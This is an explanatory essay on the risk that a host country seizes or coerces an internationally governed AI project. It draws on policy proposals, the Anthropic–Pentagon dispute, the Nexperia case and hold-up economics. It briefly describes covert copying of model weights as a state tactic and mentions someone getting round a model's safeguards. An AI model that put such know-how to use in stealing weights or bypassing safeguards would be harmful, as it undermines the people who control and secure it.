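# Host-state seizure risk for internationally governed AI projects

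## What would an internationally governed AI project be, and why does its location matter?

An internationally governed AI project is a joint effort by several governments to build advanced AI, with all of them overseeing the work. Policy researchers have drawn up detailed plans for such projects, mostly either to keep any single country from controlling the most capable systems or to let mid-sized countries build systems that none of them could afford alone. The project's data centres, offices and people have to be in some country. Host-state seizure risk is the possibility that this country's government could one day take them for itself, or use its hold over them to get its way.

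Suppose nine countries fund a project of this kind, and one of them hosts half of its chips. After several years, the project finishes training a model that can do most of the work of the project's own researchers. The same week, officials of the host country arrive at the data centre with a national-security order, replace the guards and tell the engineers to keep working under the government's control. The project's governing board condemns the seizure by eight votes to one. The host country now has the machines, the people who know how to run them and, unless the project took precautions, a working copy of the model. The other eight countries still have the rest of the chips, but the host has broken its treaty with them.

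The ninth country is a host state, or host, which is a country where the project has offices, staff or data centres. A project can have several hosts. Seizure means that a host takes control of the project's assets, by law or by force, against the will of the project's governing body. A seizure is a nationalization if the state also takes ownership through a legal act such as a statute or decree, whether or not it pays compensation. Coercion means that a host uses threats, permits, power supply, visas or pressure on staff to change the project's decisions, while the project keeps control of its assets. The ninth country would have coerced the project if it had held up an electricity permit until the board agreed to release the model early. A host that controls a majority on the board may also get much of what it wants by an ordinary vote, which is neither seizure nor coercion.

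### Three proposals

The numbers in the example come from a plan that the philosopher William MacAskill set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" because he modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project, share its profits and stop training frontier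 models outside it. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Half of its compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) would be in the United States.

MacAskill worries about a case in which "the US takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". He proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to shut-off switches, and dividing the encrypted model among the founders so that none of them can use it alone. Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty that he appends to the plan. The draft puts half the compute on US territory and gives the project ownership of the models, but it includes no immunity from the host's courts or police and no US promise to stay out of the data centres. These omissions may be an oversight more than a decision, since MacAskill offers the note as work in progress and expects many of his specifics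 to be wrong.

A host state could gain a great deal by seizing an international AI project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a companion note which argues that, if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If that is even partly right, Intelsat is a poor guide to how a host would behave, because controlling a satellite ground station could not have given a state that kind of power.

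*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a more European project, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The project would develop general-purpose AI that people can trust and turn the results into useful applications. Its first members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A central facility would handle the sensitive work, and partner institutions and several compute hubs across member countries would handle the rest. The Centre recommends setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that lets public and private partners run research together.

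The Centre proposal calls for strong protection against theft of the model and a procedure for disciplining members that pass on technology without permission or obstruct the mission, with expulsion as the last step. It does not discuss a host country taking over a site. Expulsion would do little in that case, because the host would lose its vote and its right of access but still have the data centre.

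In the third plan, the United States is one of the dangers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and resources but without the scale to keep up with the frontier on their own. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. It proposes that bridge powers pool their resources in a partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states. It names no site and leaves the membership open. Part of the compute would come from the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. The paper's forecast of five gigafactories by 2027 now looks optimistic, because the call for proposals opened only in July 2026, according to Euronews'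 *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Abecassis and colleagues advise the partnership to use as little compute in non-member states as it can, because whoever controls the machines could read its data and algorithms, tamper with a model's behaviour or cut off access when rivalry intensifies. These risks all follow from physical access to the hardware, which a member that houses a core facility also has, but they do not discuss that case. The omission is understandable, since allies planning a partnership to reduce their dependence on outsiders have little wish to write down which of them might turn on the rest, and a host inside the EU would have a great deal to lose by doing so. These are reasons to think the risk is smaller, but Abecassis and colleagues do not argue for them.

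### What exists in December 2026

No joint project of this kind is training frontier models yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that the laboratory will be a non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The Centre for Future Generations thinks a competitive laboratory needs €30 to 35 billion in its first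 three years.

Shared AI hardware on one country's soil is further along. LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer funded by the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC and six countries, will stand in Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The Czech Republic is contributing €7.37 million in return for access (IT4Innovations, 2026, *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers*). The machine will serve researchers, companies and start-ups, so much less is at stake than with a frontier model. But most members of a joint project would be in the same position as the Czech Republic, having paid for a share of a machine on territory that another government polices.

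In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An oversight body would need an office and inspectors but would not need to own the chips or the models, so its host would have much less to seize than the host of a joint development project.

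### What a host could get hold of

A project's main assets differ a good deal in how easily anyone can copy them, move them or replace them.

| Asset | Copying | Moving | Rebuilding elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Quick and cheap; the original stays intact | As easy as copying | Takes a new training run |
| Compute | Impossible | Possible, given another site with power and cooling | Takes billions of euros and a supply of chips |
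| Staff | Impossible | Depends on their consent and on the host letting them leave | Slow, because few people have the skills |
| Know-how | Partial, through code and documents | Travels with the staff | Slow, through repeated experiments |
| Power supply | Impossible | Impossible in practice | Takes new generation or a new grid connection |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever can copy and run them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. If the host seizes the weights, the other members can still have the model if they stored a backup abroad, but the backup doesn't take the model away from the host. A host that has copied the weights also can't convincingly give them back, because nobody can check that it has kept no copy.

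Compute is more like a factory. *CERN for AI* (2024), the first report on the idea from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimated the costs of a project with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at €13 billion for the chips, €5 billion for the connections between them, and €6.5 billion for the buildings and cooling. The Centre wanted the chips on no more than five campuses because they have to exchange data at very high speed during training. At least twenty-five members of a thirty-member project would therefore house none of its main compute.

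The Centre chose that scale to match the leading companies in 2026, and the cost of keeping up has risen since. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, though they warn that their method has significant limitations. If prices rise at anything like that rate, members who lose a site late in the project will find it much harder to replace than it was to build. They could still run a backup of the finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one, but they would struggle to train its successor.

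The 2024 plan also allowed for 3,000 staff, at an average cost of €500,000 a year each. Much of what such staff know is not patented, because frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. A good part of this knowledge is practical: which training methods work, which failed and how to rescue a run that is going wrong. Abecassis and colleagues also suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. A host that took the building but lost the staff might likewise have a finished model and no sure way of making a better one.

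That protection weakens as the models improve. Abecassis and colleagues themselves expect AI near or above human level to speed up innovation in the rest of the technology. A project aiming at AGI is trying to build a model that can do AI research, and if the host state seized that model, it would replace some of the people who walked out.

A host state can use the electricity supply to control a project without entering the site. The Centre's 2024 design needs 470 megawatts for the computing equipment. The Centre assumes another 25% for cooling and other overheads, which brings the total to nearly 590 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station. A project could build its own generators, but it would still need fuel deliveries and operating permits, and the host controls both.

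### Whose police, whose courts

The host state's power over the project rests on territorial sovereignty, the principle that a state has the authority to make and enforce law within its borders, and that other states may not enforce theirs there without its consent. In practice, the police, courts, customs office, immigration service and power grid regulator all answer to the host. The project's charter may declare that the data centre belongs equally to nine countries, and that may be true under treaty law, but the project has no police force. If officials force their way in, the director can call the local police, who work for the same government, or go to a local court, which relies on that government to carry out its orders.

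An embassy is on the host state's territory, although many people believe it is foreign soil. It is safe because the host has promised not to enter without consent and has its own reasons to keep that promise, including its interest in protecting its own embassies abroad. An internationally governed AI project would depend on a similar promise, but the host would have no obvious equivalent of its own abroad to protect.

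The host's authority also covers people and firms that the charter does not mention. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would contract development out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A contractor's employees, bank accounts and office leases are subject to the law of the country they are in. A host that did not want to be seen breaking into an international organisation could send its order to the contractor instead.

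## What could a host government do to the project?

A host government can interfere with a project in many ways, most of them much milder than sending in troops. The table lists seven, from least to most drastic.

| Measure | What the host obtains | When the other members would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying permits, visas or power | Time and a stronger bargaining position | At once, though they might never prove the motive |
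| Demanding access or priority use | Use of the model or the chips ahead of other members | When the demand reaches the board |
| Pressing staff who are its citizens | Inside information, or an insider's help | Only if someone reports it |
| Secretly copying the weights | The model | Perhaps months later, perhaps never |
| Searching the site | Documents and devices, possibly the weights | Within hours |
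| Installing its own managers | Command of the site and its staff | Within a day or so |
| Nationalizing the project | Legal ownership of whatever is on its territory | When the host publishes the law or decree |

A host government could coerce the project by causing delays, making demands or pressuring staff. It could seize the project by installing its own managers or nationalizing it. It could also secretly copy the project's most valuable asset, which fits neither category well because the host would gain the asset while the project carried on as before.

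### From slow permits to nationalization

Deliberate delay is hard to tell apart from ordinary bureaucracy. A data centre needs planning consent and a grid connection, foreign researchers need visas, and people who handle secret material need clearances. These take a long time even when the authorities are friendly. A Pentagon agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, before clearing it for classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If a host added another six months, the other members would struggle to show that the delay was hostile. But the delay would bring the host no closer to the model, and it would slow a project the host was helping to pay for.

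A host might instead ask to use the model before anyone else, or to run its own jobs first on the shared chips. It may not need a law to get either. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access, even though the order makes it voluntary.

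The other members would know about such a request as soon as the board received it, but they might not know what the host then did with the model. When the Pentagon ran Claude on its contractors' platforms, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. A project that installed its model on the host's systems would be in much the same position.

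Staff who are citizens of the host country are easier to pressure than foreign staff, because they usually have families, homes and future careers there. An official might ask an engineer to describe a training method, hand over a password or let someone into the building. The other members would find out only if the engineer told them, and the host could make telling them a crime. MacAskill's plan would be quite vulnerable to this, because many of the project's staff would probably be American.

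A cooperative insider could also copy the weights, or an intelligence service could steal them through the network. Sending a two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection and less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit one. The other members might become suspicious if the host's own models suddenly improved a year later, but models improve for innocent reasons too.

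Secret copying is probably the best of the seven options for a host that mainly wants the current model. The host keeps its seat on the board, its share of the profits and the goodwill of the people who will train the next model. But it needs enough chips of its own to run the copy, and encryption might make the copied weights unusable.

Searching the site is faster to organise and much harder to hide. Police with a warrant, or tax or safety inspectors, could take away documents, laptops and storage drives. Staff would normally alert the other members within hours, unless the host also imposed a secrecy order. If the project were an international organisation with the usual immunities, its host would have promised not to search it, but a contractor's offices would not be protected.

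If the host puts its own managers in charge, they can give orders to staff, sign contracts and use whatever passwords and keys the old managers had. The takeover can't stay secret for long, because the staff have to know whom to obey. The host could instead keep the existing managers and tell them that they now work for the government, as the United States did with steel executives in 1952.

Nationalization adds legal ownership, which may be worth little to a host that already controls the site, except that it makes it easier to sell access to the model or sign long contracts. A Cairo Review article says a direct US takeover of an AI company would raise questions including compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law. It expects Washington to start with reporting duties, then set conditions on training and release, then control how companies allocate computing capacity,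 and to consider nationalization seriously only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The article also warns that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over who decides how the military may use a frontier model. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what a government can do to an AI developer under existing law, although Anthropic is an American company, so this was not a case of a host government acting against foreign partners.

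The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

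Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) recounts. The Act lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic went much further, because he wanted to change the terms on which the company supplied its product. It is unclear whether the Act allows that, and no court had to decide because he chose the supply-chain label instead.

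Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, though the company would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Several agencies began cutting off access that day. On 3 March, Hegseth made the label official under two laws. One, from 2010, covers sabotage of national-security systems by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition.

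A jointly governed project could probably manage without Pentagon contracts. A ban like Hegseth's, which would have forced military contractors to choose between the Pentagon and the ban's target, would be much more dangerous, because companies that sell chips, cloud services and network equipment often sell to the military as well. A host with a large defence budget could use such a ban to cut a project off from its suppliers without entering its data centre.

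Anthropic had to challenge the government in two courts, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under the 2018 law. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction blocking the government's wider ban while the case continued. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to pause the supply-chain risk label under the 2018 law, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

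In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with the company. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their bans. Lin added that the threat to use the Defense Production Act made little sense if Anthropic was a danger to national security, since the Act would have treated the company as essential to it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael told the company that a deal was "very close".

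A week after the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law was still in force. On 25 September, the Washington court upheld it by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

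In the September ruling, the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. This matters for a joint project because what a company does to its product can make the company a risk, even if it acts openly and honestly. Anthropic argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that it still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to target deceptive sabotage.

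In a joint project, several governments would decide how the model behaves and what it may be used for. On the majority's reading, a US defence secretary could call those decisions a supply-chain risk whenever the Pentagon used the model. The law would then let the Pentagon exclude the project from its supply chain, but it would not let the government take the weights.

Anthropic says the US government's campaign against it cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the government acquired no weights, offices or board seats, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The government had more success in a separate episode in mid-2026, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, government officials, Anthropic and cloud providers largely improvised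 the decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it. A project might find it harder to resist a vague security request of this kind than an open threat, particularly if its cloud provider sides with the host.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had paid more than 30 billion yuan for it between 2018 and 2020. In September 2025, the government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency. The government was worried about how Wingtech was running the company and about Europe's supply of chips. The order allowed the minister of economic affairs to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but it left Wingtech as the owner and let production continue.

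A Dutch court then went much further than the minister. In October 2025, the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run, suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia. It also put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration, as Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports. Nexperia's own European managers had asked the court to step in, so it would be unfair to call the judges the government's agents. Still, Wingtech lost control of its company through the host's courts. The government suspended its own order in November 2025, but more than a year later Wingtech has still not regained control.

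China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which alarmed European carmakers that depended on the chips. It later relaxed the restrictions, but by then the company was already splitting up. Nexperia's court-appointed officials say that Wingtech and local managers have in effect split off the Chinese subsidiaries, which Wingtech now controls. In May 2026, Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, seeking 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia. In August, the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets and the shares in five Chinese subsidiaries.

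On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The ruling also allows the officials to look for investors willing to buy a minority or majority stake. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, and it plans to appeal. Nexperia is separately seeking about $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive told Reuters in November that the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China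 operations* (2026).

Both sides have lost heavily. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses from losing the five subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. The Dutch authorities could decide who ran the company in Nijmegen but had no power over factories in China, and Chinese courts couldn't restore Wingtech's votes in the Netherlands.

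An AI project with sites in several countries could break up in the same way. Each half of Nexperia has had to replace what it lost. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese side said it had rebuilt a domestic supply of silicon wafers after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). But if both halves of an AI project had a copy of the weights, each would have a working model and could start competing immediately.

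### Could the host's own courts stop it?

The best-known case of a court undoing a government seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary told the company presidents to keep running them for the government. On 2 June, the US Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and the owners got their mills back.

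Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman the power to seize the steel mills. The Defense Production Act did let the president take property at the time, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the Act's conditions. (Congress let that part of the Act lapse in 1953.) In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

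*Youngstown* therefore protects an owner against a president who acts alone, but gives much less protection when a statute supports the president. If Congress passed a law to nationalize a project's American data centres, the owners would probably lose them but could expect compensation. In Britain, the courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Even without a new law, a government may find an existing one that is broad enough, as the Pentagon did with the 2018 supply-chain law. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco also owed little to Black's reasoning. Lin ruled for the company on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the 2010 law, but she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, which was the argument closest to *Youngstown*.

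The bigger problem is time, because a host could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, while courts can take weeks or months to block a government's action. The steel companies' lawyers asked for an emergency order within hours of Truman's announcement, and a judge turned them down the next day. Another judge ordered an end to the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court's decision came 55 days after the seizure. Anthropic waited about four weeks for its first injunction and six months for Lin's final ruling.

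Judges sometimes issue emergency orders within a day, but somebody has to ask them, and a host that planned carefully would finish copying the model before the project's lawyers knew anything was wrong. A court could still forbid the government to use its copy. That order would give some protection in a country where officials generally obey judges and where a secret programme to run a stolen model might leak. It would give less if the government classified the programme, or if a few weeks with the model were enough to gain a lasting advantage.

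Courts offer better protection for things that a host can't copy. The steel companies recovered their mills in working order after nearly two months. A project that won its case could likewise recover its chips and buildings and put its own director back in charge, but the host might still have a copy of the model.

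## When would a host gain from seizing it?

If courts are too slow to stop a seizure, the project's safety depends largely on whether the host government expects to gain from one. Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly for mines, oil fields and factories. A government that seizes a foreign company's mine gains the mine, but it may deter other companies from building new ones.

### Bargaining power after construction

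In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it tax breaks and other favours. Once it has spent the money on something it can't move, such as a mine, the host can ask for better terms, and the company usually does better by accepting them than by leaving.

Vernon applied the idea to natural resources. It can apply even when the host is neither poor nor lawless. Britain, for example, changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times between 1978 and 1982, taking it from 45% to 75% (Thomas and Worrall, 1990, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*).

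Economists call the general problem "hold-up". One party makes an investment worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party uses that to change the deal. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay for and $1,500 a day to run, so the printer just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can break the agreement and offer $3,600, and the printer will take it. If there were no other publisher nearby, the offer could fall to just over $2,500, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs.

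This is coercion rather than seizure, because the publisher never takes the press. How much a host could extract from an AI project in the same way depends on the project's next best option. Even if the host let the chips leave, the project would have to abandon its buildings and lose months of training. A half-finished site abroad would let the board refuse larger demands. But it would be expensive and might never be used, which is the kind of waste Klein and colleagues expect when people fear hold-up.

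They discuss two main remedies. One is for a single owner to hold both sides of the relationship, but an AI project can't buy its host. The other is a long-term contract, which either a court enforces or the parties keep because they want each other's future business. Since the court may belong to the host, the project's contract depends heavily on the parties wanting that future business.

Bargaining power can also shift towards the investor. Thomas and Worrall cite research on the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to depend on foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them. An AI project might win similar support if the host's banks and hospitals depended on its models. That support would be less reliable if the government could seize the models and keep the service running.

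### Promises that no court enforces

Thomas and Worrall worked out when a host would keep its word even if no court could force it to. In their model, a company decides each year how much to invest, and the host then takes either its agreed share of the output or all of it. If the host takes everything, the company never invests there again.

If the host and the company dealt with each other only once, the host would keep everything, and a company that foresaw this would not invest. The result is the same over any fixed number of years. In the last year the host has no future business to lose, so it would seize, and the company won't invest. The host then has nothing to lose in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Thomas and Worrall therefore assume the relationship continues indefinitely. The host keeps its word if its share this year, plus the present value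 of what it expects later, is worth at least as much as everything it could seize now. An agreement that always meets this test is "self-enforcing".

A simplified version for an AI project is that the host keeps its word if

s/(1 − d) ≥ G − K

Here s is the host's yearly benefit from cooperating, and d, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives next year's benefit relative to this year's. G is the value of what it could seize, and K is the harm it would suffer from the other members' retaliation. A cooperating host gets s this year. Next year's s is worth ds to it today, the following year's is worth d²s, and so on, for a total of s/(1 − d). A host that seizes the project gets G but suffers K and gives up that total.

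Suppose that s is 5 and K is 40. These numbers are invented, and so are all the others in the examples that follow.

| Weight on next year (d) | Value of the seizable assets (G) | Value of cooperating | Net gain from seizing | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 40 | Cooperates |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 40 | Seizes |
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 | −10 | Cooperates |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | −10 | Cooperates |

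With G at 80, the host gains from seizing the project when d falls below 0.875. If the members cut G to 30, for example by spreading the data centres across countries or splitting the keys to the model, even the impatient host leaves the project alone.

A government can have a low d without being short-sighted, because d also reflects how likely the arrangement is to last. Suppose a government values next year at 95% of this year but thinks the project has a 40% chance of collapsing each year. Its d is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, and cooperation is worth less than 12 to it. A host is therefore more likely to seize a project that seems to be failing, as long as the project still has something worth taking.

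The timing of the host's rewards matters too. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company does best by paying the host nothing at first and more later, provided the host doesn't mind risk. At d = 0.9, getting 5 every year is worth the same to the host at the outset as getting nothing for three years and about 6.9 a year after that. By the fourth year, though, a host on the delayed schedule has nearly 69 to lose instead of 50. An AI project could copy this by holding back much of the host's profit share, or its priority use of the chips, until the years after the most valuable model is finished.

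The draft treaty in MacAskill's Forethought note is an interim arrangement, which the members must replace within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. They may well renew it on similar terms, but a host that doubts this has less future benefit to lose by seizing the project, just when the project is worth most.

Thomas and Worrall also assume that the host can't run the business without the company. They say that relaxing this assumption would add a term to the host's gain without changing the general results. With AI, that term could be very large, since the host could keep using a seized model.

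### Retaliation and hostages

Threats of retaliation deter a host only if it believes the other members will carry them out. After Brazil nationalized a telephone company in 1962, the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and didn't meet its obligations within six months. The president used it once, against Sri Lanka in 1963, after Sri Lanka had nationalized several American oil companies' distribution facilities. Sri Lanka responded by taking almost all the rest of the petroleum marketing business. As Thomas and Worrall explain, it had already lost the aid, so it had nothing more to lose. The United States in effect dropped the policy in 1973.

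The members of an AI project would do better to hold several penalties in reserve than to impose them all on the first day. They would also have to act quickly. If the penalty of 40 in the example arrives three years late, a host with a d of 0.9 discounts it to about 29. The gain from seizing rises to just under 51, so the patient host seizes the project after all.

The host can also raise K by handing over something valuable in advance. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls this a hostage, after the old practice of rulers exchanging relatives to secure a treaty. In his example, a supplier must buy special equipment to fill an order that the customer may later cancel, so the supplier charges more to cover that risk. If the customer agrees to forfeit a sum equal to the cost of the equipment if it cancels, the supplier can charge less, and both can plan as efficiently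 as if they were a single company.

A host could do the same by leaving money in an account abroad or putting some of its computers on other members' territory. In the example, the impatient host gains 40 from seizing and 10 from cooperating, so a deposit of just over 30 would change its decision.

But the other members might be tempted to keep the deposit. Williamson warns that whoever holds a hostage can provoke a breach, or find a technical one, and then keep the hostage. He suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one as a hostage, because the other side will be less keen to keep her. By the same logic, the host should pledge something that it values highly and the other members don't. That would deter the host, but it would give the others little compensation after a real seizure. The members would probably need an outside body to decide when the host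 had forfeited its deposit.

### One decisive model or many gradual steps

So far, G has been a one-time gain. If the first country to control an AGI could stay ahead of everyone else, the gain would recur every year, and a patient government would value it more than an impatient one would.

Suppose the seized model would bring the host 15 a year permanently, with s still at 5 and K at 40. At d = 0.9, that benefit is worth 150 today, so seizing the project would gain the host 110 after retaliation, compared with 50 from cooperating. At d = 0.5, the benefit is worth only 30, less than the 40 the host would lose to retaliation, so the host cooperates. A far-sighted government has more reason to seize the project here, so a stable host with a long planning horizon is reassuring only if the advantage from a stolen model would fade.

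Retaliation may also come too late. Trade sanctions take time to hurt, and a host with a far better AI than anyone else's might soon find ways around them. But frightened countries may retaliate more harshly than usual. MacAskill's Forethought note lists threats that other countries could make to stop the United States from building AGI alone, ranging from withholding chipmaking equipment to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They could make the same threats against a host that seized a joint project. Fast progress could therefore raise both G and K, and much would depend on whether the other members could act before the host used the model.

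The host's beliefs about the speed of progress matter more than the actual speed. MacAskill contrasts a US leadership that expects AI to be about as important as electricity with one that thinks an intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In January 2026, he thought the first attitude was more likely. A government could hold that attitude when it signed the treaty and change its mind when it saw what the project's newest model could do.

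If progress is gradual and rivals can catch up, repeated dealings restrain the host much better. A stolen model soon goes out of date, and the host needs the project's staff and partners to build the next one. Companies have long used this kind of dependence to protect themselves. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When it later revived the project, it planned to invest in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," said an executive quoted by Thomas and Worrall. An AI project could likewise send each new generation of chips to a site only after the host had behaved well with the last one.

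But gradual progress makes slow coercion more likely. Suppose the other members would lose 20 by leaving the host, and their d is also 0.9. Losing 2 a year to the host would add up to the same loss, so they would put up with any smaller yearly demand. The host might ask for extra computing time one year and a say in appointments the next, and each request would be too small to justify moving. These gains would also give the host less reason to seize the project, because its yearly benefit from cooperating would rise from 5 to nearly 7. A project could survive for decades this way while its host gained more and more control.

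### Are AI projects more tempting than arms makers?

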